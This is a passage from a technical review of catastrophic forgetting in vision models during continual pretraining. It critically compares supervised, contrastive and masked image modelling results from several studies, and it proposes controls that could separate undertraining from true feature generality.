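| BEiT, one epoch | 82.51 → 77.06 | 89.41 → 88.50 |
| ViT, linear probe | 91.90 → 48.25 | 82.39 → 68.27 |
| BEiT, linear probe | 52.75 → 52.51 | 52.04 → 56.76 |

The paper's main text describes the role of architecture as negligible and says that the larger models did not differ significantly from the smaller ones. The figures for ViT don't support this. The smaller ViT lost 13.1 points after fine-tuning and 43.7 on the probe, while the larger one lost 5.2 and 14.1. For the 12-layer models, switching from labels to masked patches reduced the fine-tuning loss by 9.5 points, and making the supervised model larger reduced it by nearly as much, 7.9 points. The summary table classes supervised transformers as forgetting and masked ones as not forgetting, yet the large ViT's loss of 5.2 points is not far from the small BEiT's 3.7.

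They acknowledge in their appendix that the large ViT forgot less, and add that fine-tuning was unstable. Accuracy usually peaked after one epoch and then dropped quickly, so the large model's figures may be less reliable. BEiT still forgot less than ViT at both sizes, so that part of the conclusion stands.

The comparison of ResNet101 with the small ViT also suggests that architecture may matter. Both were supervised, but ResNet101 lost seven more points after full fine-tuning and 22 more after one epoch. Cossu and colleagues see no clear evidence that convolutional networks are more prone to forgetting. That caution is reasonable with one model of each kind, but the comparison is also too small to show that architecture makes no difference.

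### Whether supervision is the cause

ViT and BEiT differ in more than their objective, and it is not entirely clear which versions Cossu and colleagues used. They say only that the models came from Hugging Face, a site for sharing trained models, and were pretrained on ImageNet. At least two versions of BEiT fit that description. Hugging Face's *BEiT (base-sized model, pre-trained only)* describes one trained without labels on 14 million images from the larger ImageNet-21k. The version in Hugging Face's *microsoft-beit-base-patch16-224* was then also trained on the labels of the standard ImageNet. If they used this second version, BEiT was not purely self-supervised at the start. Its low probe score makes this unlikely, since training on labels should have made its features much easier to classify linearly.

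The same uncertainty exists for ViT. The model in Hugging Face's *vit base patch16 224 in21k* was trained only on the labels of ImageNet-21k, while the one in Hugging Face's *Vision Transformer (base-sized model)* was trained on those and then on standard ImageNet. In either case, ViT and the BEiT trained without labels had used a similar pool of about 14 million images, so their data were fairly well matched. But the two designs represent the position of a patch differently, and they also summarise an image differently, with ViT using an extra vector and BEiT averaging the patch vectors.

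The test images were also prepared differently from those in BEiT's original training, which normalised colour values (rescaled them to a standard range). Cossu and colleagues report that they skipped this step when they tested BEiT on CORe50. Fine-tuning can adapt an encoder to such a change, but a probe can't, so this may have contributed to BEiT's 52.75%. It can't fully explain that score, because they also skipped normalisation for ViT, which scored 91.90%.

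The supervised models and BEiT also had different tasks during the five stages. Cossu and colleagues do not explain how they divided iNaturalist. If each part contained different species, the supervised models had to learn new classes at every stage, while BEiT's task stayed the same. Both supervised models had their largest drop at stage 2, on the probe and after fine-tuning. Without a description of the parts, there is no way to tell whether the second part was larger, had more new classes or looked less like ImageNet. The supervised models might have forgotten much less if every part had contained the same species.

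The evidence also comes from one sequence and one control dataset. The language half of the study shows that testing on one or two datasets can miss forgetting in a model that learns by prediction. RoBERTa's losses on the emotion task and a test of inference were both small, and alone would have suggested almost no forgetting. Cossu and colleagues then ran SentEval, a collection of 20 smaller tests. RoBERTa did worse than before on nine of the ten that measure how well its features transfer to other uses, by up to 4.4 points. It lost 6.2 points on another test, which required it to notice an out-of-place word. There was no comparable set of tests for vision.

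The most serious gap is that nobody checked what BEiT learned from iNaturalist. For language, Cossu and colleagues tested whether continual pretraining helped with the new material, to rule out the possibility that a model forgot nothing because its features had stayed the same. RoBERTa's accuracy at classifying abstracts rose from 80.35% to 83.24%. Cossu and colleagues skipped this test for vision to limit the number of experiments. BEiT's weights must have changed somewhat, since its fine-tuning accuracy fell and the large BEiT's probe accuracy rose by almost five points. In their CKA comparison, BEiT's late layers had changed less than those of the supervised models, but that would also be true of a model that had learned little.

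How much an encoder's weights change depends partly on the learning rate, which scales each update. The article gives this rate for continued training on abstracts but not on iNaturalist. According to Ecosyste.ms' *continual-pretraining-nlp-vision* (2022), a listing of the study's code, supervised and masked training used separate scripts and configuration files. Even identical learning rates would not make the comparison fair, because the two losses produce updates of different sizes. A better control would be to compare forgetting between models that had improved by similar amounts on new iNaturalist images.

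## Training from scratch on successive groups of classes

Fine-tuning scores fell for all three of the main models that Cossu and colleagues tested, which were fully pretrained at the start, whereas Yoon and colleagues started from random weights and saw fine-tuning scores rise under every objective. On the first group of images, the supervised model gained 7 points over the sequence and the masked model gained 13. The only loss was in the supervised model's linear-probe score. Later training may have helped because it added new kinds of images, or because the models had barely trained by the end of the first stage.

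### The setup

Yoon and colleagues train each model on nine groups of 100 ImageNet classes in turn and keep the tenth group for testing. They split CIFAR-100 the same way, into ten groups of ten classes. The training objectives are supervised learning, contrastive learning with SimSiam, and masked image modelling with SimMIM. In the base comparison, none of the models uses replay or any other method to reduce forgetting. The encoders are the Base vision transformer and Swin-T, a smaller transformer whose layers apply attention within local windows. Yoon and colleagues do not specify which encoder produced the main results.

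The stages are short. For ImageNet, each stage uses only 10% of a group's training images, or about 12,800. The supervised model trains on them for 60 epochs and the other two for 100, because methods without labels may need longer to converge. With batches of 128 images, this is about 6,000 updates per stage for the supervised model and 10,000 for SimMIM.

Both the linear probe and fine-tuning use the tested group's full training set of about 128,000 labelled images. Fine-tuning lasts 30 epochs, which is about 30,000 updates if the batch size is again 128. Fine-tuning therefore trains the encoder for three times as many updates as a SimMIM stage, on ten times as many images.

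They also tuned learning rates separately for each objective. SimMIM's fine-tuning rate was ten times the supervised model's and the highest they tried, so a higher one might have improved its scores.

### Accuracy on the first group

The table shows percentage accuracy on the first group of ImageNet classes. The paper reports the final accuracy and the change, so the score after the first stage is the final accuracy minus the change.

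| | After the first group | After all nine | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, fine-tuning | 65.02 | 71.90 | +6.88 |
| SimSiam, fine-tuning | 57.20 | 64.38 | +7.18 |
| SimMIM, fine-tuning | 59.92 | 73.18 | +13.26 |
| Supervised, linear probe | 39.64 | 33.66 | −5.98 |
| SimSiam, linear probe | 9.46 | 17.10 | +7.64 |
| SimMIM, linear probe | 12.70 | 17.46 | +4.76 |

Positive numbers in the paper's last column mean a gain, not forgetting, even though the column is headed "negative backward transfer". Yoon and colleagues use the usual sign for backward transfer and note in the caption that higher is better. SimMIM therefore gained twice as much as the supervised model.

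Only the supervised model got worse on the linear probe. It lost at least 15% of the probe accuracy it had gained in the first stage, and a larger share if an untrained encoder scores well above zero. Its final score was still nearly double SimMIM's.

Fine-tuning gives a different ranking. SimMIM was 5 points behind the supervised model after the first group and 1.3 points ahead after the ninth. The final lead is small, and the ImageNet scores have no measure of spread. The difference in gains is more substantial, with SimMIM improving by 13 points and the supervised model by 7.

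The CIFAR-100 results favour SimMIM on both tests.

| | After the first group | After all nine | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, fine-tuning | 75.5 | 79.3 | +3.8 |
| SimSiam, fine-tuning | 36.7 | 49.3 | +12.6 |
| SimMIM, fine-tuning | 70.6 | 88.9 | +18.3 |
| Supervised, linear probe | 70.3 | 70.3 | 0.0 |
| SimSiam, linear probe | 39.8 | 45.7 | +5.9 |
| SimMIM, linear probe | 61.9 | 73.0 | +11.1 |

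On CIFAR-100, the supervised model's probe accuracy did not fall. Yoon and colleagues suggest that training on CIFAR-100 damages the features less because its images are simpler and less varied than ImageNet's. They repeated the experiment with three different orders of the groups, and the supervised probe changed by an average of 0.03 points, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each group has 1,000 test images, so those figures fit two runs with no change and one with a gain of a single image. This is suspicious, because it is hard to see how an encoder could train on eight more groups and end with almost exactly the same score each time. The scoring may have counted losses as zero, although nothing in the paper indicates this and its ImageNet results do include negative values. Without an explanation, the result is weak evidence that supervised features resist forgetting on CIFAR-100.

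### The held-out group

None of the models trained on the held-out tenth group before the test, so higher accuracy on it cannot come from remembering it. On ImageNet, fine-tuning accuracy on this group rose with the number of earlier stages under all three objectives, and SimMIM did best. On the linear probe, the supervised model did better than the other two. Yoon and colleagues show these results only in charts, one of which is ambiguous because its caption refers to the held-out group but its axes are labelled as the first group.

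The paper opens with two curves for supervised training. As training goes on, accuracy on the first group falls when measured with a linear probe, while accuracy on the held-out group rises when measured with fine-tuning. Accuracy on the first group also rises after fine-tuning, so the apparent trade of old knowledge for general ability is due at least as much to the choice of test as to the choice of images.

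The appendix indicates that the CIFAR-100 accuracies from the three reordered runs are for the held-out group. After fine-tuning, SimMIM averaged 86.17% and the supervised model 70.47%, with standard deviations of 1.99 and 7.91 points. On the probe, the averages were 67.53% and 62.53%, a gap smaller than the supervised model's spread of 6.58 points. SimMIM's fine-tuning average on groups it had never trained on is close to the 88.9% it reached on the first group in the main run. The comparison is rough because the classes differ, but it suggests that SimMIM retained little that was specific to the first group.

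Yoon and colleagues also report accuracies for the held-out ImageNet group, but their experiment was designed to test their own fine-tuning method and does not cleanly compare objectives. The models trained on the first five groups under different objectives, then all trained with labels on the next four, using every image in each group. These are the baseline results on the tenth group after fine-tuning, in per cent.

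| Objective for the first five groups | After group 6 | After group 7 | After group 8 | After group 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 64.56 | 69.06 | 75.06 | 77.80 |
| SimMIM | 68.34 | 72.22 | 77.38 | 80.12 |
| MAE | 42.19 | 52.07 | 63.07 | 71.19 |

The model that started with SimMIM had a lead of 3.8 points over the one that started with supervised learning, which shrank to 2.3 by the end. The model that started with MAE was 26 points behind the SimMIM one after group 6, although both had learned by predicting hidden pixels. This gap is much larger than the one between SimMIM and supervised learning, so SimMIM's success in the main comparison may not extend to other MIM methods trained this briefly. All three models were still improving at the last stage, the MAE one by 8 points, which suggests that none of them had finished learning generally useful features.

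### General features or more training

Yoon and colleagues explain the results by saying that the models "learn improved task-general features when easily forgetting task-specific knowledge". They support this with an analysis of attention, which indicates that the layers rely more on local detail as training continues.

The forgetting part of this explanation fits the supervised ImageNet model. Its probe accuracy fell while everything else about it seemed to improve, and a lack of training cannot explain a fall. Forgetting probably took away more than the measured 6 points, because training on eight more groups of photographs must also have taught the encoder some features that help with the first group. The base results show no sign of forgetting for SimSiam and SimMIM. Their probe accuracy on the first group rose, so if they lost any class information, they gained more than they lost.

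The gain in general features may have a simpler explanation. A model trained on 12,800 images for a few thousand updates is badly undertrained, so almost any further training would improve its features. On this account, the later groups help because they prolong training, and SimMIM gains more because its features start further below the quality they could reach.

This is plausible because each stage involves so little training. One hundred passes through 12,800 images is 1.28 million image views, the same as a single pass through ImageNet. Xie and colleagues, who developed SimMIM, used 800 such passes in their scaling experiments. One stage here is therefore about 1/800 of a normal SimMIM run, and all nine stages together are about 1%. Masip and colleagues note that self-supervised methods are generally limited by their need for more data and more iterations, and that small datasets at each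 stage make this limitation worse.

Yoon and colleagues also report that a model pretrained on all of ImageNet scored 87.48% on the first group, both with a linear probe and after fine-tuning. After the nine stages, the supervised model scored 33.66% with the probe and 71.90% after fine-tuning. More than half of its fine-tuning accuracy therefore appeared only once the encoder had trained again, on ten times as many images of those classes as it had seen in pretraining. Without the score of a randomly initialised encoder after the same fine-tuning, we cannot tell how much the pretraining contributed.

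Measuring only the first group adds to the problem. Backward transfer normally averages over all earlier datasets, but the main results cover only the first, whose starting score comes from the least trained model in the sequence. A comparison for the seventh group, say, would start from a model already trained for seven stages, so undertraining would matter less. The first group is also followed by the most stages in which the model can relearn what it lost, an effect Hess and colleagues found on MiniImageNet, so forgetting is likely to look mildest on that group.

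### Controls that would separate the explanations

The most direct control would train a model for the same number of updates on the first group alone. After the first stage, SimMIM would continue for another 80,000 updates on the same 12,800 images, with the original sequence's learning rate schedule. If its fine-tuning accuracy also rose from 60% to about 73%, longer training would be enough to explain the gain. If it stayed near 60%, the gain in the original sequence must have depended on the new images.

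The original design also makes it possible to separate the effect of new classes from that of new images. It leaves 90% of the first group's images unused, enough for eight more stages of 12,800 new images each, all from the same 100 classes. A model trained on these would match the original sequence in both updates and number of images, so any remaining advantage of the original sequence would come from its wider range of classes. The explanation based on general features seems to require such an advantage.

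Both controls should be scored mainly on the held-out group, because a model trained for nine stages on the first group has an advantage when tested on those classes, especially if it was trained with labels.

Hess and colleagues used a related control in their 2023 supervised experiments with ResNet-18. Before each task, they reset the network to random weights, then trained it on that task for as long as the sequential model had trained in total, so it got 50 epochs on the first task, 100 on the second, and so on. They intended the control as a lower bound with no transfer between tasks, but it also shows what a model can learn from one task given equal training time. They discuss Yoon and colleagues' paper only briefly, noting that it allows the whole network to retrain during the test, and do not repeat its comparison with masked models.

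A suitable joint-training reference is also missing. The model that reached 87.48% was pretrained on all of ImageNet, so its result doesn't show what a model could have learned from the nine small samples together. In their 2026 experiments, Hess and colleagues used two such references, the model that trains at each stage on all the data so far and one that trains on all the data from the start. The gap between the two shows how much repeated rounds of training reduce a network's ability to learn. Having both references here would show whether SimMIM's final 73% was close to the best possible result for so little data or well below it.

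### Evidence from other experiments

Nobody seems to have run these controls on a masked model in this setting, but studies of how much data MIM needs include similar experiments. El-Nouby, Izacard and colleagues (*Are Large-scale Datasets Necessary for Self-Supervised Pre-training?*, 2021) reduced ImageNet to 10% and then 1% of its images, and increased the epochs from 300 to 3,000 and 30,000 to keep the number of updates the same. The 1% version has about 12,800 images, as many as one of Yoon and colleagues' groups, though it covers all 1,000 classes. They then measured accuracy on iNaturalist 2019.

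| | Full ImageNet | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT | 75.2 | 74.5 | 74.1 |
| Supervised | 75.8 | 75.0 | 71.6 |

BEiT lost only 1.1 points with 1% of the images, so 12,800 images can be enough for good masked pretraining if the model trains on them for long enough. El-Nouby and colleagues tested SplitMask, their own variant of MIM, on the 10% subset and found that training for nearly 3,000 epochs was crucial, though the model overfitted slightly when training went on for very long. Extending SimMIM's first stage to the length of all nine stages would mean only 900 passes through its 12,800 images, far fewer than BEiT's 30,000, so overfitting would probably not spoil the control.

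The range of classes also seems to matter little. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On Data Scaling in Masked Image Modeling*, trained SimMIM on images from 100 ImageNet classes and on a similarly sized 10% sample of images from all 1,000 classes, and the results after fine-tuning were almost the same. Their study shares an author, Yue Cao, with Yoon and colleagues' paper. Xie and colleagues also found that extra images brought little benefit when training was short, and their shortest runs involved about 200 times as many image views as one of Yoon and colleagues' SimMIM stages. Lu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Delving Deeper into Data Scaling in Masked Image Modeling*, similarly concluded that how they sampled the pretraining images made little difference in most cases.

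Most of SimMIM's 13-point gain, then, probably came from additional updates, and almost any photographs would have worked. This explanation is weaker for supervised learning, because the supervised model in El-Nouby and colleagues' experiment lost 4.2 points when it had only 1% of the images. Supervised learning seems to depend more on new examples, so Yoon and colleagues' supervised model may have learned something from the later groups that it would not have learned from more passes through the first.

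If undertraining explains the gains, they should disappear when the model is already well trained. Hess and colleagues tested this with supervised learning by taking a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and training it further on successive small groups of classes from MiniImageNet, whose images resemble ImageNet's. Measured by linear probes, the features quickly lost much of their initial generality. Hess and colleagues also cite Kim and Han, who found severe forgetting in the features of models first trained on half of a dataset.

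The fine-tuning results of Cossu and colleagues fit the same pattern. Their BEiT had completed a full pretraining run before it was trained on iNaturalist, and it lost 3.7 points on household objects, whereas SimMIM, whose first stage was 1/800 of a normal run, gained 13 points. The two experiments also used different methods, images and test tasks, so the starting point may not fully explain the difference. But a gain in fine-tuning accuracy by a model that was nearly untrained at the start is poor evidence that a fully trained masked model would not forget.

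## How forgetting depends on the sequence of datasets

In the experiments described so far, the later images resembled the earlier ones. Models were trained on ImageNet and then on photographs of plants and animals, or on one group of ImageNet classes and then another. A masked model can forget much more when the later images are of a different kind. In *Beyond Cosine Decay*, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained an MAE on ImageNet, then on photographs of scenes, and then on satellite images. Its linear probe accuracy on ImageNet fell from 60% to 33%.

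### From photographs to satellite images

The encoder, the Base vision transformer, trained first on ImageNet, then on about a million Places2 photographs of scenes in 365 categories, and then on FireRisk, a set of 91,000 satellite images. Singh and colleagues chose this order so that the distribution shift would grow from stage to stage. Each stage lasted 300 epochs. The first stage alone involved 300 times as many image views as one of Yoon and colleagues' SimMIM stages, so this model had learned much more that later training could erase.

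The table shows the run without replay, which used MAE's usual cosine schedule. The learning rate rises at the start of each stage and then falls almost to zero. After every stage, Singh and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new linear probe on each dataset.

| | ImageNet | Places | FireRisk |
|---|---|---|---|
| After ImageNet | 60.34 | 30.56 | 60.05 |
| After Places | 49.97 | 32.26 | 60.13 |
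| After FireRisk | 33.39 | 23.40 | 62.30 |

Backward transfer was −17.91 points. A mismatched head cannot explain this, because a new probe was trained each time. The cosine schedule was not the main cause either, since replacing it with the schedule that Singh and colleagues recommend raised the final ImageNet score only to 36.38%.

Much of the drop in accuracy on Places came from losing features the encoder had learned on ImageNet. Training on Places raised accuracy on that dataset by only 1.7 points, and training on FireRisk then lowered it by 8.9. This left the encoder 7 points below its accuracy before it had trained on any Places images.

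FireRisk also caused more forgetting than Places, with far less training. With batches of 4,096 images, the Places stage took about 73,000 updates and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 10.4 points, while the FireRisk stage took about 6,700 and lowered it by 16.6. The larger drop may be because satellite images look less like ImageNet, but FireRisk is also much smaller, probably less varied, and came last. Training on a subset of 91,000 Places images for 300 epochs would show how much forgetting a small dataset causes by itself.

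FireRisk accuracy is a poor measure of what the encoder learned. Singh and colleagues report a forward transfer of 15.43 points, which is the average advantage over an untrained encoder on Places and FireRisk just before training on each. The pretrained encoder scored 30.56% on Places and 60.13% on FireRisk at those points, so the untrained encoder's two scores must add up to about 60%. The untrained encoder is very unlikely to have scored more than a few per cent on Places, which has 365 kinds of scene, so its FireRisk score would be about 55% or more. Pretraining on the earlier datasets therefore improved FireRisk accuracy by only a few points.

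Singh and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on CIFAR-10, with five stages of two classes each and a transformer of 7 million weights. Without any remedy, average probe accuracy at the end was 58.16% and backward transfer was −17.65 points, almost the same as in the large experiment. It isn't clear whether the probe chose between two classes, where guessing gives 50%, or among ten, where 58% would be a fairly good result. In Yoon and colleagues' experiment, SimMIM's probe accuracy on the first group of CIFAR-100 rose by 11 points, so masked models' accuracy on earlier data can rise or fall even when the images are quite similar.

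### The contrast with BEiT

Cossu and colleagues' BEiT kept its probe accuracy of about 52% through five stages of iNaturalist. One reason may be that iNaturalist resembles ImageNet, since both consist of photographs, including many of animals. Another may be that BEiT predicts codes instead of pixels. Cossu and colleagues also tested on images of 50 household objects, whereas Singh and colleagues tested on the 1,000 classes of the original training data.

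Measured forgetting can depend heavily on the choice of test images. After the Places stage, the MAE had lost 10 points on ImageNet, but its FireRisk score had risen from 60.05% to 60.13%. Testing on FireRisk alone would have suggested that the model had forgotten nothing.

Singh and colleagues cite Cossu and colleagues' paper as evidence that self-supervised models do better than supervised ones in continual pretraining. Their results contradict only the stronger claim that masked models do not forget. They trained no supervised model on this sequence, so a supervised encoder might have lost less than 27 points on ImageNet, or much more. They also tested only one order of the datasets. They report no fine-tuning scores, so it is unclear how much of the lost accuracy further training would restore.

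### Masked models on medical and aerial images

Forgetting in a masked model can persist after fine-tuning. In *Continual Self-supervised Learning*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained one transformer by masked modelling on clinical reports, chest X-rays, CT scans, MRI scans and pathology images, in that order. After each stage they fine-tuned it on a COVID-19 classification task with about 14,000 labelled chest X-rays. Without any method to reduce forgetting, accuracy fell from 95.0% to 89.7% after the CT stage.

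Unlike the iNaturalist experiment, this study includes a control network trained from scratch on the labelled X-rays. It reached 82.36%, so pretraining added 12.6 points, and the CT stage removed about 42% of that gain. A model pretrained on CT scans alone reached only 85.37%, so some of the benefit of the X-ray stage remained.

The change from X-rays to CT scans is extreme because CT scans are three-dimensional and enter the network through a different first layer. Ye and colleagues also start each stage with a randomly initialised decoder, so their masked model lacks the unchanged head that MIM can normally keep. As with FireRisk, the damage came from a small dataset. It had 10,594 CT scans, while the previous stage had 356,309 X-rays.

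Luo, Rui and colleagues (2025), in *InvCoSS*, used the same sequence and also described the forgetting on chest X-rays as severe. They took the figures for their comparison methods from Ye and colleagues, so their finding may not be an independent replication.

Joint training is an imperfect baseline when the data are this different. A model trained on all five kinds together reached 92.24% on chest X-rays, against 95.55% for a model pretrained on X-rays alone. Ye and colleagues attribute this to conflicts between the kinds of data. A sequentially trained model could therefore match the jointly trained one and still do worse on X-rays than a specialised model.

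Scores did not fall substantially in an experiment with more closely related images. In *Continual Self-Supervised Learning with Masked Autoencoders in Remote Sensing*, Möllenbrok, Rasti and Demir (2025) trained an MAE on four sets of aerial and satellite images in turn, each with 15,000 to 25,000 training images. They tested it on a separate aerial dataset with a nearest-neighbour classifier and a precision score suited to images with several labels. Without any method to reduce forgetting, the score was about 50% after the first stage and 60.33%, 61.29% and 61.12% after the next three.

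This is weak evidence against forgetting, because Möllenbrok and colleagues did not retest the model on the earlier datasets. Later stages could have added some useful features while destroying others. The jump of about ten points at the second stage also suggests that the model was undertrained after the first stage, much like Yoon and colleagues' SimMIM.

### Varying the shift on purpose

All these datasets differ in size, variety and difficulty as well as in appearance. Hu, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *How Well Does Self-Supervised Pre-Training Perform with Streaming Data?*, controlled the shift more carefully. They trained ResNet-50 networks either with labels or with the contrastive method MoCo-v2, on four kinds of sequence:

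- **Instance:** four random quarters of ImageNet, each with all 1,000 classes. There is almost no shift.
- **Random class:** four groups of 250 ImageNet classes, chosen at random.
- **Distant class:** four groups of about 250 ImageNet classes, with similar classes kept together so that the groups differ as much as possible. Hu and colleagues judged similarity with WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning.
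- **Domain:** sketches, photographs, paintings, quick line drawings and clip art, all from a collection called DomainNet.

Within each sequence, the stages had almost the same number of images. For every sequence except the instance sequence, Hu and colleagues rotated the order of the groups so that each came first once, then averaged the results.

For the ImageNet sequences, they measured how far the sequential model fell short of joint training after four stages, in average linear probe accuracy on 12 other datasets. They also used a nearest-neighbour test to measure backward transfer on the pretraining data. All figures are in percentage points.

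| Sequence | Supervised, gap to joint | Contrastive, gap to joint | Supervised, backward transfer | Contrastive, backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | 4.83 | 1.04 | −9.45 | +3.61 |
| Random class | 10.68 | 1.13 | −20.63 | −5.17 |
| Distant class | 15.75 | 4.62 | −40.43 | −13.24 |

Both models did worse as the shift grew, and the supervised model did worse throughout. But it was already 4.83 points behind joint training on the instance sequence, where the images hardly changed. Hu and colleagues reset its classifier at every stage, and it trained on only a quarter of each class's images at a time. Either could lower the quality of its features without any distribution shift.

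Going from the instance sequence to the random class sequence changes the images a little and the supervised task a lot. In the random class sequence, the supervised model had to distinguish 250 new classes at each stage, whereas in the instance sequence it trained on the same 1,000 classes throughout. The supervised model's gap grew by 5.9 points, while the contrastive model's rose only from 1.04 to 1.13. Most of the supervised model's increase therefore probably came from the labels.

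The comparison between random and distant classes isolates the effect of semantic distance better, because the number of classes and images stays about the same. The supervised gap grew by 5.1 points and the contrastive gap by 3.5. Greater semantic distance therefore hurt the contrastive model nearly as much as the supervised one, and most of the contrastive model's advantage was already present with random classes. However, the distant groups also put similar classes together, which gives the supervised model a finer distinction to learn within each stage.

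The backward transfer figures probably exaggerate the supervised model's forgetting. Hu and colleagues seem to have tested each model on the images it had trained on. A supervised network can memorise the labels of those images, which raises its score right after training, and then forget them in later stages. That would explain why it lost 9.45 points on the instance sequence, even though every stage teaches the same classes.

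Their formula also differs from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's in that it averages over all later stages, not just the last, and includes the dataset the model has just trained on, whose change is always zero. It gives −8.6 for the MAE's probe scores on ImageNet, Places and FireRisk, whereas Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's gives −17.9. The contrastive model's −13.24 on the distant sequence therefore doesn't mean that it forgot less than the MAE.

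On the domain sequence, Hu and colleagues tested the models only with a few labelled examples per class. The contrastive model fell clearly short of joint training, and the supervised model fell further short. The researchers reset the supervised model's classifier at every stage here too, so it had to relearn the mapping from features to classes each time. The results therefore don't show how a supervised model that keeps its classifier would perform when the images change but the classes stay much the same.

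Hu and colleagues also tested a longer sequence, splitting images from 2,000 classes at random into eight stages. The gap between sequential and joint training grew for both objectives but stayed much smaller for the contrastive one. BYOL, a self-supervised method that does not push different images apart, behaved much like MoCo-v2 on the distant sequence.

They also found a case where accuracy fell for a reason other than forgetting. One of the distant groups contained most of the dogs and cats. When they added the groups without pets to joint training, the contrastive model got worse at recognising pet breeds, although it was still trained on all the dog and cat images. A fall in accuracy on a separate control dataset can therefore mean that irrelevant images have diluted the training, so such experiments need a jointly trained model for comparison.

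### What carries over to masked image modelling

Hu and colleagues' supervised results bear directly on the comparison with MIM, although a ResNet may forget differently from a vision transformer. Their contrastive results show that a model trained without labels can still forget more when the images change more. MIM has no special protection against this, and the MAE's losses after Places and FireRisk fit the same trend.

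The sizes of the contrastive gaps do not carry over to masked image modelling. If a stage consists mostly of dogs, MoCo-v2 has to separate dogs from other dogs, which is a different problem from separating dogs from trucks. An MAE's task stays the same whatever the classes, so a change of classes may affect it less. Xie and colleagues found that SimMIM learned about as well from 100 classes as from 1,000, which is consistent with this.

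A change in how the images look could affect an MAE more. An MAE predicts pixels, and line drawings or satellite images have very different pixel statistics from ordinary photographs. If this is right, an MAE trained on Hu and colleagues' sequences would nearly match joint training on the random classes, and perhaps on the distant classes, but fall well behind it on DomainNet. Nobody seems to have tested this.

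### Task similarity

In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) trained small convolutional networks with labels on CIFAR-10 and found that forgetting sometimes increased and sometimes decreased when the new data differed more from the old.

Similarity between tasks had opposite effects on forgetting in two experiments. In the first experiment, a network learned to distinguish either two animals or two vehicles. It forgot less when the second task was from the same category than when it was from the other. In the second experiment, the network first learned four classes, such as deer, dog, ship and truck. When it then learned to tell cats from horses, it forgot the two animals more than the two vehicles.

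Ramasesh and colleagues explain this with a simplified model. After the first task, they freeze the features and let only the final layer learn. One training step on the new images then changes the output for an old image *x* by

change = −η × sum over new images *x′* of Θ(*x*, *x′*) × error(*x′*)

where η is the learning rate and Θ measures the overlap between the two images' features. The error term is the slope of the loss with respect to the output for the new image. If the old and new features do not overlap, Θ is zero and the old outputs stay the same. If the two tasks are identical, the overlap is large, but the network already solves the new task, so there is little error to correct and nothing that would harm the old answers. Forgetting is worst in between. As a toy example, if the overlap is *s* and the error is 1 − *s*, their product is zero at *s* = 0 and *s* = 1, and largest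 at *s* = 0.5.

The overlap depends on what the network has learned to distinguish. A network trained only to tell animals from one another has not learned to separate animals from vehicles, so their features still overlap, and training on vehicles disturbs its earlier predictions about animals. Learning both kinds separates their features.

Two further experiments support this account. Ramasesh and colleagues blended images and labels from an old and a new task in different proportions and found that forgetting was greatest at intermediate blends. They also added a third class to the first task, filled with images from categories outside both tasks. This encouraged the network to represent unfamiliar images differently, and it then forgot less.

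However, this model describes forgetting only in the output layer. Its features never change, so a new linear probe would show no forgetting at any level of similarity. The real networks behaved somewhat like this. In their ResNet, accuracy on the first task fell from 77.1% to 59.2% after training on the second, but a new linear classifier trained on the network's internal activations reached 75.9%. The middle-similarity rule may therefore be a poor guide to forgetting in the features that continual pretraining is supposed to preserve. This may also be why Hu and colleagues, who tested features, found steadily more forgetting as the groups of classes grew further apart.

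There is too little evidence to draw such a curve for masked models. The most unusual dataset, FireRisk, caused the most forgetting in the MAE, so there is no sign yet that very different images cause less forgetting than moderately different ones.

### Order

The order of the datasets can greatly change backward transfer even if the model is just as prone to forgetting. Singh and colleagues started with the broadest dataset, ImageNet, and ended with the narrowest. An MAE trained only on ImageNet scored 30.56% on Places and 60.05% on FireRisk, close to the 32.26% and 62.30% that the sequential model reached right after training on those datasets. If the order were reversed, the scores after each stage were similar, and training on ImageNet then erased everything the model had learned before, backward transfer would still be only about −2 points.

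A broad final dataset can hide complete forgetting that a narrow one would expose, because the model relearns most of the lost features from the broad data. Hu and colleagues rotated the order of the datasets, which averages out some of this effect and makes their comparison between objectives fairer.

Ye and colleagues compared two dataset orders for masked models, but only with their own method for reducing forgetting, which includes replay. Accuracy on chest X-rays was 94.31% when X-rays came second of five and 95.70% when they came last. Accuracy on a pathology task was 93.75% when pathology images came first and 95.76% when they came last. The effect of order would probably be larger without this method.

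### Dataset size and number of classes

The size of the first dataset affects forgetting differently from the size of later ones. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of scale on catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, found that large pretrained ResNets and transformers resist forgetting much better than networks trained from scratch, and that resistance improves with the size of both the model and the pretraining dataset. But models pretrained on a lot of data can still lose robustness, as the title of *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) indicates. Its benchmark involves fine-tuning a pretrained model on one dataset related to ImageNet and measuring how its accuracy changes on the others.

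A small later dataset seems risky for masked models, judging by FireRisk and the CT scans, where a few thousand updates did substantial damage. But both datasets were also very different from the earlier ones, and no experiment has varied the size of the later dataset while keeping the kind of image fixed. El-Nouby and colleagues' experiments with 1% of ImageNet suggested that supervised models need more distinct images than masked models to learn good features, so small later datasets could be even worse for them.

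The number of classes per stage matters mainly for supervised training, where it defines the task. MIM therefore has an advantage in experiments that divide one dataset by class. This advantage may shrink when the classes stay the same and only the images change.

The number of classes in the test also affects how much forgetting is visible. On the random class sequence, Hu and colleagues' supervised model had a backward transfer of −20.63 points when only its top prediction counted, but −7.03 when the right answer could be among its top five. Much of the loss was therefore confusion between a few likely classes. This kind of forgetting could go undetected in a test with only a few easily distinguished classes.

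### The missing comparison

As of late 2026, no published study seems to have trained supervised and masked models on the same sequence of distinct datasets. Cossu and colleagues compared the two objectives on parts of a single dataset, as did Yoon and colleagues. Hu and colleagues used DomainNet, which contains very different kinds of images, but the model they trained without labels was contrastive. The studies of masked models on scenes, satellite images and medical scans have no supervised counterpart.

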